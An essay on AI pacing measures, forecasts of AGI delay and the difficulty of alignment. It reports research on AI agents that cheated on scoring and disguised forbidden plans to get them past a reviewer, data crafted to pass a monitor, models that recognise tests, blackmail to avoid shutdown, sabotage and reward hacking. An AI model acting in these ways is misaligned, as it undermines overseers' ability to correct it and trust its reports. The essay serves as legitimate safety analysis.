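On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pre-training its next model by at least six weeks. OpenAI had stopped after incidents, but Amodei said no specific incident or concern prompted this delay (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The run will start in January at the earliest (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). More than 100 employees are moving to safety work, and Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as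 Amodei seeks a speed limit*).

Anthropic also adopted an experimental waiting period. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making later models more capable. In the same essay, Amodei asked Congress to require every frontier company to wait longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and to let an agency extend the wait. His outline of a law also includes risk assessments, mandatory outside testing and embedded evaluators, and it would let the government block the training or release of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. He wants individual states to be able to set stricter rules in most areas, and Mowshowitz (2026) strongly agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

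The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, goes much further. The bill has not become law. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development, according to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, 2026).

### How much time these measures buy

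The length of a pause can differ greatly from how long it delays AGI. Lifland put Anthropic's measures into the AI Futures Model and found that the six-week delay to pre-training postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. In the same model, the 14-day waiting period would delay a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) by about two weeks and TED-AI by about four weeks if Anthropic kept it up throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research.

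The difference comes from what each measure delays. During the six weeks, Anthropic's researchers can keep looking for better methods, and the run that starts in January can use whatever they find. A waiting period delays the point at which each new model can speed up work on the next. Each wait delays progress by less than its full length, because the researchers keep working with the previous model in the meantime.

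Lifland estimates that a legal wait of 60 to 90 days would delay a SAR by about two months and TED-AI by three and a half to five months. The estimates assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which is broader than Amodei's proposal. His proposal covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company might be able to avoid some of the waits by releasing many modest updates.

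Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14 days almost laughably short. He supposes that there might be six more generations of Claude between the start of rapid self-improvement and dangerously capable AI. Six 14-day waits would add at most 84 days, even if all other work stopped during each one. Lifland views the experiment more favourably, partly because it lets a company practise a technique it may later need to use for longer.

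### The Swift Centre's forecast

In December 2026 Oscar published forecasts from a panel that the funder Macroscopic Ventures had commissioned from the Swift Centre, an organisation of professional forecasters. The panel estimated the chance that pacing would delay TED-AI by at least 1, 6, 12 and 24 months, both for delays that the US government imposes and for any deliberate pacing, including voluntary measures. Its pooled estimate was a 19% chance that deliberate pacing of any kind would cause a delay of a year or more.

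Oscar filled in the delays between those thresholds and got a median of about 4 months and a mean of about 8. The mean is twice the median because a few long delays count for a lot. Suppose that delays under 4 months average 1.5 months, and that delays of between 4 and 12 months average 7:

delays under 4 months: 0.50 × 1.5 = 0.75 months  
delays of 4 to 12 months: 0.31 × 7 = 2.17 months  
left for delays of a year or more: 8 − 2.92 = 5.08 months  
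average length of those delays: 5.08 ÷ 0.19 ≈ 27 months

So a delay of about eight months is rather unlikely, even though that is the average. The forecast is closer to a good chance of a delay of a few months or less and roughly a one-in-five chance of a delay of about two years.

The panel's members disagreed widely about how likely a one-year delay was to become a two-year delay, with answers from 17% to 80%. Combined with the pooled 19% chance of a one-year delay, these answers imply a 3% to 15% chance of a two-year delay. Much of the disagreement was about China. Some forecasters expected it to catch up quickly if the United States slowed down alone, which would put pressure on Washington to end the pause. Forecasters also differed on how likely the two countries were to agree to a joint pause.

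The forecasters also disagreed about the government's role. Four gave a 25–30% chance that the US government would cause at least one month of delay, and four gave 55–70%. The average of the eight is around 45%, which none of them gave as an estimate.

The panel thought state governments were more likely than the federal government to attempt pacing but less able to cause a major delay. Federal action would work better, but it needs either the President's support or a two-thirds majority in both chambers of Congress to override his veto. Trump's remark about brakes suggests he is unlikely to support it for now, at least without a catastrophe. The alternative is a voluntary slowdown, which the forecasters thought would be hard to extend from one or two companies to all the companies near the frontier.

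By Lifland's estimates, existing measures could just about produce the one-month delay that some panellists attributed to them, but nearly all of it would have to come from the 14-day waiting period. Anthropic would have to continue the experiment for years if necessary, and its competitors would have to stay behind it in the meantime.

Oscar recommends treating the panel as one important input without deferring to it completely, which seems right. Generalist forecasters have a good record on near-term events, and a question about Congress and the White House is closer to their usual work than one about mathematics benchmarks. But nobody has a record on this question, and the pauses of 2026 are too short to test a forecast about year-long delays.

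### From a no-pacing timeline to an all-in timeline

To allow for pacing, a forecaster draws an arrival date at random from a no-pacing timeline, draws a delay from the pacing forecast, and adds them:

**all-in arrival date = no-pacing arrival date + delay**

Repeating this many times gives a new distribution of dates. Oscar did this separately for each AI Futures Project forecaster. He began with the model's August distributions for TED-AI, shifted them to match November's earlier dates, and added the Swift delays. The added delays made the median date 7 to 9 months later.

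The median date can shift by more than the median delay of about 4 months, because medians don't necessarily add up unless one of the two quantities is certain. Suppose delays of 0, 1, 4, 10 and 25 months are equally likely. Their median is 4 months and their mean is 8, like those in Oscar's conversion. If TED-AI were certain to arrive in exactly 30 months without pacing, the median all-in date would be 34 months away, and the shift would equal the median delay.

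Now suppose instead that TED-AI is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 60 months. The no-pacing median is still 30 months. With pacing, the chance that it has arrived within 38 months depends on the delay:

| Delay | Latest no-pacing date that still gives arrival by month 38 | Chance of arrival by then |
|---|---|---|
| 0 months | Month 38 | 63% |
| 1 month | Month 37 | 62% |
| 4 months | Month 34 | 57% |
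| 10 months | Month 28 | 47% |
| 25 months | Month 13 | 22% |
| Average | Month 30 | 50% |

The median has moved by 8 months, the same as the mean delay. When the arrival date is very uncertain, a long delay moves the median more than a short one because it pushes more of the early scenarios past the old median. The shift equals the mean delay exactly only if arrival is equally likely at every point in the relevant period. If the most likely dates come early and the probability then tails off, the shift can be slightly larger, as in some of Oscar's results.

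The panel gave no threshold above 24 months, so the mean depends on a guess about how long the longest delays would last. The median date is less sensitive to this guess, because once a delay puts a scenario past the median, lengthening the delay further doesn't change the median.

The result probably includes some double counting, because the November timelines already allow for existing measures and some panellists also counted those measures towards the delay. By their figures, this could account for up to one of the 7 to 9 months.

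The median also doesn't show the change that matters most for planning, which is in the chance of reaching the end of 2028 without TED-AI. That chance might rise from about 20% to about 40%, and this is the source of the doubling that Oscar suggests for medium-term work. TED-AI would still be more likely than not to arrive by the end of 2028.

### If pacing is likelier on some timelines than others

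Oscar's conversion treats pacing as equally likely on every timeline, although he expects governments to do more when they have longer to react. The next table shows how much this matters, using the five delays above. In the second row, every scenario gets the same delays. In the third, scenarios in which TED-AI would arrive within 30 months get delays half as long, and later scenarios get delays one and a half times as long. The fourth row reverses this. The mean delay is 8 months in all three rows.

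| Assumption | Median date moves by | Chance of TED-AI within two years |
|---|---|---|
| No pacing | 0 months | 40% |
| Same delays on every timeline | 8 months | 27% |
| Longer delays on long timelines | About 5 months | 33% |
| Longer delays on short timelines | 10 months | 25% |

If Oscar is right about governments, the median should move by less than he calculated, and the next two years are more dangerous than the simple conversion implies.

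The evidence for this is suggestive at best. The forecasters who expected AGI soonest gave lower odds of government action, but they may differ from the others in more than their timelines, perhaps by having less confidence in Congress. Their answers also covered only government-imposed delays. Voluntary pauses could be more likely on shorter timelines, since faster progress causes more incidents and more alarm inside the companies. All three of the companies' own stoppages came in a year of unusually fast progress.

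### Why dangerous worlds pause more often

OpenAI's pauses followed misbehaviour by its models, which fits Oscar's point that pauses are likelier in the worlds where AI is most dangerous. Some invented numbers show how far ignoring this would inflate an estimate of the total risk:

| | Dangerous world | Safer world |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of major pacing | 40% | 10% |
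| Takeover risk without pacing | 60% | 10% |
| Takeover risk with pacing | 30% | 5% |

Someone who treats pacing and danger as unrelated would average the two worlds and get a risk of 35% without pacing and 17.5% with it. Pacing happens a quarter of the time overall, so the total comes to about 31%. But the worlds that never slow down are mostly the safer kind:

dangerous and no pacing: 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30  
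safer and no pacing: 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45  
risk without pacing: (0.30 × 60% + 0.45 × 10%) ÷ 0.75 = 30%

dangerous and pacing: 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20  
safer and pacing: 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05  
risk with pacing: (0.20 × 30% + 0.05 × 5%) ÷ 0.25 = 25%

total risk: 0.75 × 30% + 0.25 × 25% ≈ 29%

The total falls only slightly, from 31% to 29%, but the effect on the comparison is much larger. Pacing halves the risk in both kinds of world, yet the risk is 25% in worlds with pacing and 30% in those without it, so pacing looks almost useless. Anyone who later judges pauses by outcomes in the places that had them will face the same problem.

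The argument depends on dangerous AI being visibly dangerous. A model that hides bad aims well might cause fewer accidents than a clumsy one with harmless aims, in which case a few years with few accidents would not be reassuring. The attack on Hugging Face was visible partly because the agents were not careful enough, or not skilled enough, to hide it.

### Arguments over whether a pause would work

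Amodei thinks the pause that people asked for in 2023 made little sense, because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models could not yet act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying alignment on those models to learning about human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He thinks today's models provide a lot of evidence about what goes wrong, so this objection no longer holds.

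OpenAI's summer pause partly supports his view. The company had a list of weaknesses and spent the pause working on them. But that work was mostly security engineering, where people know roughly what they have to build. A pause of several years would have to produce research results that nobody can schedule. If it also stopped companies from training stronger models, researchers could study only the models they already had. The 2023 objection would then apply again if the worst failures appear only in stronger models.

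Delay also has drawbacks. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5–10 years, and if the cures come later, some people they would have saved will die. Investors might also withdraw if a pause prevents the growth they paid for. Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading on the day it announced its delay, less than two weeks after its stock market debut. Investors evidently didn't expect a six-week delay to do the company much harm, but one morning's trading doesn't show how they would react to a two-year halt. Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, argues that slower development goes more smoothly and is therefore faster in the end. If that is true, pacing is a better business decision but is less likely to delay AGI by much.

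Competition between companies is a more serious obstacle. It led Anthropic to drop its promise in February, and if one company voluntarily delays, that may only change which company gets to AGI first. A law that covers everyone would solve this, and OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also supports pacing through joint action by companies and government measures. The companies still have to agree on what to limit. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took staff through three proposals from the industry, and predicts that getting all the frontier developers to agree will be very hard.

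Amodei would let the government block a model whose safeguards are inadequate for its capabilities. Officials would have to judge how dangerous each model is, and Lifland thinks those judgements will inevitably be disputed while the science of risk assessment is so weak. He supports giving the government this power anyway, but would prefer a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research. An inspector can measure computing power without deciding whether a model is safe. A cap would also slow the search for better methods, which a delay to a single training run barely affects.

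The most influential objection to a pause in Washington concerns China. Amodei calls a full pause "infeasible and undesirable", in part because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. But he also thinks the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, and has other ways to hold China back, such as controls on chips. Mowshowitz agrees about this. Their reply is fairly convincing for a delay of a few months, which requires a lead of only a few months.

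It doesn't work for the many years Lifland thinks are necessary, and he accepts that the American lead is nowhere near that long. He proposes pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, using the pause to show China that the United States is serious, and trying very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China's government proved determined to race regardless, American companies would resume, but as slowly as they could without losing, while the United States tried to slow China down.

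If this failed, the United States would have lost whatever part of its lead it used up during the talks. That loss is hard to estimate. Chinese developers who rely on American models and methods would slow down too, but those who can make progress on their own would not. Much of the panel's disagreement about long delays stems from different views on the size of this loss and the odds of a deal. Oscar suspects that the forecasters underrated one route to a longer delay, in which a short pause gives people time to take notice and governments time to pass a law that extends it.

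## Evidence on how hard alignment is

Lifland thinks alignment needs a slowdown of many years, while Amodei expects a slowdown of a year or two to help a great deal. Both are judging technical difficulty, which depends on how much research is needed and how much of it must be done in sequence, where adding people can't speed it up. Alignment could therefore take decades even if it requires fairly little work in total.

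### Work that has to happen in sequence

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for its pessimism about alignment, illustrates this with a toy model. In it, aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 divide into five-year pieces, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 consist of four problems that each take 25 years of continuous thought. Researchers can work on all four at once, but hiring more people won't solve any of them in less than 25 years.

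If AGI is 26 years away, there is one year to spare, so anything that brings AGI two years closer makes success impossible, even if it also completes all 900 years of the other work. Soares uses this to criticise researchers who justify advancing AI capabilities by saying that they learn about alignment along the way. He thinks a large number of people could find out most of what these researchers learn later, for instance by observing how models behave. He thinks new concepts are harder to hurry, and doubts, for example, that anyone could have found general relativity without years of rethinking. He also thinks some fields advance only when a new generation grows up with a flawed framework and sees past it.

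Critics reply that mathematics and theoretical physics are unusually sequential, and that engineering goes much faster in wartime. Soares's defenders answer that alignment is not yet an engineering problem, because nobody knows even in principle what a solution would involve. Other critics doubt that a complete theory is needed. They argue that if rough methods are good enough to align AI of about human ability, that AI can help align its successor, and so on as long as alignment stays ahead of capabilities.

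AI labour also differs from extra staff because an AI can think faster than a person. That shortens the thinking in a chain but not the time spent waiting for experiments:

**length of the chain = (thinking time ÷ speed-up) + waiting time**

If Soares's 25 years were 20 years of thought and 5 of waiting, AI that thinks ten times as fast would cut them to 2 + 5 = 7 years. AI that thinks a hundred times as fast would still need just over five. Pure theory involves almost no waiting, so AI would speed it up the most, if it can do the conceptual part well.

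Geoffrey Irving is hopeful about this. He was chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute and now holds the same position at Resolution, a new organisation that works on aligning superintelligence. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he points out that few people have tried to build a theory of alignment, so some of the missing ideas may be fairly shallow. A good mathematical definition might then bring progress within six months or a year. AI is also good at proofs, because a computer can check them. But if alignment requires decades of deep theory, he thinks the prospects are very poor.

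Slowing AI development would not provide enough time for a plan that needs decades. The Swift Centre's forecasts imply at most about a 15% chance of even a two-year delay. If alignment requires 25 years of research that must be done in sequence, it almost certainly won't be ready in time unless AI can shorten that work.

### Anthropic's three scenarios

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) treats difficulty as a spectrum from very easy to impossible and divides it into optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios. Some of these have variants that favour different work:

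| Scenario | How hard alignment is | What becomes worth doing |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Existing training methods are already largely sufficient | Reduce misuse and the harms of automation, and help policymakers with shifts in power |
| Intermediate, fairly easy | Catastrophe is possible, but a large research effort can prevent it | Keep improving present methods, such as training models to follow written principles |
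| Intermediate, fairly hard | As above, but improving present methods is not enough | Work out how models function internally |
| Nearly pessimistic | Safety is far out of reach for now | Put collective effort into safety research and halt AI progress in the meantime |
| Pessimistic | Nobody can control a system much more capable than people | Collect evidence that safety methods fail, and persuade institutions to stop dangerous development |

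Anthropic favours a portfolio aimed mainly at the intermediate scenarios, where research has the most influence on the outcome. It also wants better ways to measure how safe a system is, which are useful in every scenario. In the pessimistic scenario, these measurements would convince other people that the danger is real.

The scenarios mostly describe how much work alignment takes and leave out how much of it has to be done in sequence. This matters in the middle rows, where a company could handle a large problem by hiring more people if the work can be divided, but solving it might require a pause if each step depends on the last.

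Anthropic also warns that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful AI exists, so good behaviour in today's models is weaker evidence than it seems that alignment is easy. The 2026 experiments are useful mainly as evidence about the middle of the table.

### AI agents that fix measurable failures

The most encouraging of these experiments comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). They gave AI agents ten failures to reduce, including deception, prejudice against social groups and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). For each failure, five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked in parallel on a small open model for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the literature, propose a training method, train the model for about half an hour on one chip, and post the result for the others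 to build on.

Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. The score on each was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

**gap closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)**

A model that goes from 40% to 70% has closed half the gap to 100%. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of this fraction across the benchmarks, which is zero if the model fails to improve on even one benchmark. They never saw the test questions, and the rules barred them from copying the behaviour of a stronger model. The team also rejected methods that made a model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

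For all ten failures, the leading method improved the model's score on another benchmark that the agents did not know about. The selected methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and nearly always reduced the failure when another AI probed the model in open-ended conversations. But they did not eliminate the failures. In two sycophancy runs used as a comparison for simpler versions of the system, the complete system closed only 23% and 29% of the gap.

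Chen and colleagues also paid 28 researchers, who averaged two and a half years in AI safety, to spend up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' winning method was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts and so probably benefited from some luck. In a more informative comparison, 30 runs that started from a human idea did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, so a lack of suggestions from experienced researchers was not what limited the agents.

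This is good evidence that AI can take over much of the divisible work, at about $4 an hour compared with the $150 paid to the researchers. It provides little evidence about sequential work, because each trial was short and the agents mostly adapted known methods. On sycophancy, 98% of their proposals were versions of one approach, which built on published work. People also had to choose the benchmarks, and agents that optimised only one benchmark found nothing that worked more generally. Chen and colleagues expect slower progress on failures that appear only when an AI works for days, since each trial would take much longer.

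In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of the slightly stronger Opus 4.8. Sonnet tested more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set had about 2,400 examples and brought the model to 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. This test is closer to the real problem, in which a weaker overseer has to align a stronger model, but the two models scored 156 and 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. That gap is less than two months of progress at the 15 points a year that the AI Futures Project assumed. The early version had already received some alignment training, and the audit covered only the ten failures that Sonnet was trying to fix.

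Chen and colleagues confirmed that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. A few agents disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the automated reviewer. None of these attempts became a reported result, but the agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection. An agent that tried harder might be much more difficult to catch.

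### Safety checks that models can pass

Automated search can also find ways around safety measures. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked Claude to produce training data that would teach bad behaviour to a small model used only for research. The data had to pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses to screen its training data, and Claude could practise against the monitor. Claude succeeded after enough attempts, mostly by using fiction and role-play.

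The result shows that data can look harmless and still teach bad behaviour, which makes alignment harder even without an attacker. It does not mean that production models are easy to corrupt, because the researchers deliberately made this contest one-sided and screening is only one of several defences. Developers can use the examples to improve their monitors, but they will then need to repeat the search, because passing one monitor's check does not guarantee what a model will learn from the data.

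Tests of the finished model have a different weakness. Models have begun to notice when someone is testing them, and they should get better at it as they become more capable. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of the situations that it takes to be real, but never when it recognises a test:

it recognises 80% of tests: 0.20 × 5% = 1% measured misbehaviour  
it recognises 95% of tests: 0.05 × 5% = 0.25% measured misbehaviour

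The second model appears four times as safe as the first, although both behave equally badly in real use.

The best available evidence that awareness of tests is not hiding misbehaviour on a large scale comes from *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026), by Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. His team measured this awareness in Claude Opus 4.5, partly by examining the model's internals. They removed a set of training data that was causing much of the awareness, and the final model was both less aware of tests and less misaligned. If awareness had been hiding a lot of bad behaviour, measured misbehaviour should have risen. Leike concludes that awareness has some effect, but a minor one compared with the real improvement in alignment. He wrote this in January and only about Anthropic's models, so developers need to repeat the check with each generation.

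Leike also reports that, in Anthropic's tests, some simple additional training almost eliminated cases in which a model working as an agent acted against the people it worked for, for example by blackmailing someone to avoid a shutdown. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, however, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) report four more failures in frontier models working as agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. Developers seem able to fix most failures once they know about them, but it is much less clear that they are running out of new ones to find.

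### Systems more capable than their overseers

Many researchers on both sides agree about present models. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that tries to break its alignment methods, writes in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that he considers most current language models "pretty well aligned". Leike is more optimistic than he has ever been, but he describes today's work as alignment "on easy mode" because people can still read and understand what models produce. This was true in all the experiments above, and the main dispute is over what will happen when people can no longer understand what models produce.

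Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso, an alignment researcher, quit his job because he thinks current alignment strategies will be enough. Models learn a lot about human values from the text they train on, which many people did not expect ten years ago. He also argues that progress is smooth and new models are expensive, so no single model will gain a decisive advantage. If so, developers can fail many times and learn from each failure.

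Leike is optimistic because of a plan that does not require developers to align a superintelligence directly. They need only build an AI that is as good as people at alignment research and that they can trust to do it. Human experts can still follow this AI's work, and it can then work out how to align a superintelligence. The experiment by Chen and colleagues makes the first half of this plan look more realistic.

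The second half is the weak point. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated research could go wrong even if the AI isn't sabotaging it. Much of alignment research consists of judgements that are hard to check, so an AI could produce convincing work with serious errors that nobody notices. Developers would then be confident in a system they had failed to align. A commenter on Leike's post adds that human scientists catch one another's mistakes partly because they make different ones, while copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Chen and colleagues' results can't answer this objection, because their experiment used benchmarks to judge success.

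Irving, who co-wrote the paper with Bowkis, is far more worried than Leike. In October he gave about a 50% chance that everyone will die because of smarter-than-human AI (Irving 2026, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*). He does not claim the number is precise. It reflects his view that the most basic disagreements about AI safety are unresolved and will probably remain so until it is too late to change course.

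His main technical reason is that training depends on a person or system recognising good behaviour. He told 80,000 Hours that a Go program trained only against a weak opponent learns tricks that beat that opponent, then loses badly to a strong one. Similarly, an AI much more capable than its overseers could learn to satisfy them without doing what they want. He saw a milder failure at Google DeepMind, where a model that had learned to avoid racism when answering factual questions wrote viciously racist poems once the team trained it on poetry. More capable models probably generalise better than that one did, but nobody has data on how they will behave beyond human level.

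AI companies plan to solve this by having models help to supervise other models. Irving gives an example of how that can fail, from an experiment with people at OpenAI. Two debaters argued over the answer to a physics problem before a judge who did not know the problem. A dishonest debater could win by making an argument so long and complicated that neither debater could find the flaw. The honest debater might suspect a flaw but could not show it. Irving says researchers still have no good solution, and thinks there is a considerable chance that AI supervision of a superintelligence will run into the same problem.

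Irving thinks companies will notice if poor supervision makes a model weak and will correct its training, but they may get no such chance after an alignment failure. He accepts that some people expect poor supervision to hold back capabilities too, since the badly trained Go program ends up bad at Go. To illustrate the difference between the two kinds of failure, he supposes that each happens in 20% of model generations. After a capability failure, the company loses one generation of models. If an alignment failure lets the model take over, the chance of getting through three generations is 0.8³, or about 51%.

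Irving and Garriga-Alonso differ most on whether people can recover from a misaligned model. If they can, a 20% failure rate is a serious nuisance that practice will reduce. If they can't, alignment has to work the first time on systems unlike any that researchers have tested. Experience with present models supports Garriga-Alonso's view, because developers have recovered from every failure so far, but none of those models was capable enough to take over.

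### Comparing the risk estimates

Several people have turned their views into probabilities. Apart from Irving's, the figures below come from Transformer's report.

| Person | Estimate | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Irving | About 50% | Everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI |
| David Dalrymple, of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency | 5–8%, down from 40–50% | AI causes human extinction, even with no further progress on alignment |
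| Ryan Greenblatt | 7% | Existential risk from misalignment, if countries coordinate and invest heavily in safety |
| Amodei | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" |

None of these figures is a direct estimate of technical difficulty. Greenblatt's is similar to Dalrymple's, but the two are not directly comparable because Greenblatt's assumes a strong political response. Irving's takes account of people's actions as well as the technology. MIRI is more pessimistic than anyone in the table. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) predicts human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods.

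Dalrymple's change of mind shows how much weight one can put on present models. Going from 45% to 6.5%, the middles of his two ranges, means that the odds of extinction fell by a factor of about twelve:

before: 0.45 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 0.82  
after: 0.065 ÷ 0.935 ≈ 0.07  
change: 0.82 ÷ 0.07 ≈ 12

That shift would be justified only if what he learned were about twelve times as likely in worlds where humanity survives as in worlds where it does not. Someone who thinks that models would behave well at this stage in almost any world should hardly update. For example, if the present behaviour were 90% likely in the safe worlds and 70% likely in the others, the same starting estimate of 45% would fall only to about 39%. Most of the disagreement is therefore about how to interpret evidence that everybody has already seen.

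How hard alignment is also depends on the standard of success. Dalrymple's 5% could count as good news for alignment research, but the AI researcher Stuart Russell thinks companies need to make their systems "millions of times safer" to reach the level of risk people accept from nuclear reactors. By that standard, alignment remains very hard even if Dalrymple is right.

### Results that would change the estimate

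The most informative results would come from tests in which the overseer is clearly weaker than the model but the experimenters know the right answer. One such result would be the honest side reliably winning long debates between AIs before a judge who could not have solved the problem alone. According to Irving, current models lose accuracy after a couple of exchanges, so they can't yet test this method well. Leike's team worked on hard-to-check tasks for much of 2025, made little progress and does not really know why. A method that worked on those tasks would be strong evidence that alignment is easier than Irving fears. If these methods don't improve while models keep getting better at everything else, the estimate of difficulty should rise.

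A harder version of the Sonnet experiment would also help. The overseer could be a year behind the model instead of two months, and independent auditors could look for failures the overseer had not been trying to fix. The auditors should also retest the model after long training on other tasks, since Chen and colleagues did not check whether their improvements survive that. Success under these conditions would be considerably better evidence than another high score on the same ten failures.

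Reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, already provides some evidence that alignment is hard. Irving notes that deployed models still do it even though developers have tried hard to remove it. If it disappears even in unfamiliar situations, and researchers can rule out test awareness as the reason, that would be a real sign of progress. A model that passes every audit and then causes serious harm in use would be much worse news than a failure that the audits caught. A proof that a whole class of supervision methods breaks down beyond human level would also be much worse news, although it might show researchers which methods to try next.

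Evidence about whether alignment requires a long chain of sequential steps will probably come from theory. AI can already prove major theorems, so a well-funded group that uses it should make fast progress if the main shortage is labour. If such a group finds definitions within a year or so that correctly predict how new models behave, that would suggest the chain is short. If several such groups have plenty of AI labour and still can't agree on what they need to prove, Soares's model will look more accurate.

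## Why experts are surer about technical questions than strategic ones

Irving can explain exactly how a dishonest debater beats an honest one, because he saw it happen in an experiment. He is much less exact about strategy. He writes that people's actions over the next two to ten years will determine whether humanity survives smarter-than-human AI, but a researcher with two years would choose quite different projects from one with ten. Alignment researchers are often sure that a training method has a particular flaw but have no firm view on when AGI will arrive, whether governments will act or which research agenda matters most.

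Funders need answers to both technical and strategic questions, so it matters whether experts' greater confidence about the technical ones reflects greater knowledge. Research on expert judgement suggests that it mostly does, but also gives reasons to distrust confidence as a guide.

### Two conditions for skilled judgement

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career studying errors of intuition, while Gary Klein studied the skill of people such as fire commanders. They expected to disagree, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they reported that they mostly agreed. An expert's intuition deserves trust if the environment is regular enough to provide reliable cues and the expert has had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them. Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* describes a consensus since the 1990s that expertise develops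 only under particular conditions.

Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Sick infants show early signs, and the nurses have seen many such infants, so they can spot a dangerous infection before the blood test turns positive, even if they can't at first explain how. A stock trader may have just as much experience but has no such cues to learn, since the price already reflects any useful public information.

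Whole professions differ in the same way. In *Competence in experts* (1992), Shanteau argued that researchers had reached opposite conclusions about experts largely because they had studied different fields. He found real expertise among astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, mathematicians and livestock judges, and poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors did well at some tasks and poorly at others. An auditor may be good at checking unpaid invoices and bad at noticing fraud, for example. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think it is the norm.

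People are bad at noticing where their expertise stops. As a psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate. Kahneman and Klein explain that confidence often depends on how well the information fits together, whatever its quality. A forecast of how AI will transform the world can be coherent, with each step making the next more plausible, and still rest on little evidence.

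### Tetlock's political forecasters

The best-known test of strategic judgement is Philip Tetlock's study of political experts. *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011) reports that about 280 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists made some 28,000 forecasts. The project ran for almost 20 years so that Tetlock could compare the forecasts with what happened. Each question had three possible outcomes, such as economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%, and the experts rated how likely each one was (Collins, *Expert Political judgment*).

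The average expert in Tetlock's study did slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than a simple rule that predicted more of the same. Experts also answered questions outside their own fields, which let Tetlock see what specialist knowledge added. In *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, Collins reports that this knowledge increased their confidence more than their accuracy. Gardner and Tetlock say that the benefit of extra knowledge levels off at roughly what an attentive reader of a good newspaper knows.

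Style of thinking mattered more to forecasters' accuracy than credentials did. Tetlock called one group hedgehogs because they applied one big idea to everything, and they often called outcomes certain or impossible. He called the other group foxes. They used many kinds of evidence and were less sure of themselves. The foxes' forecasts were better than chance and sometimes beat the simple rule, while the hedgehogs' were worse than chance.

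Kahneman and Klein concluded that long-term political forecasting is impossible, which may be a little too pessimistic. In the Knowledge at Wharton interview *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock said that his later work on superforecasters had shown that good forecasters can be found and trained. But even in good conditions, skilled forecasters can predict only so far ahead. Gardner and Tetlock count weather forecasters among the best-calibrated professionals ever studied, but a weather forecast for more than a week ahead is little better than a coin flip.

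### Testing a claim fifty times or once

A claim about a training method usually meets both of Kahneman and Klein's conditions. The agents in Chen and colleagues' experiment could train a small model and see its score in about half an hour, and even slow tests rarely take months. A forecast that the United States and China will sign an AI treaty can be tested at most once.

An invented example shows how much this matters. Two researchers both say they are 80% sure whenever they make a claim. The first is right 80% of the time, but the second is right only 60% of the time. Suppose an observer doesn't know which of them is which, and watches one of them make a single claim that turns out to be true:

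one claim, true: 0.8 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 1.3 times as likely from the better researcher

If the observer instead sees fifty claims, of which forty turn out to be true:

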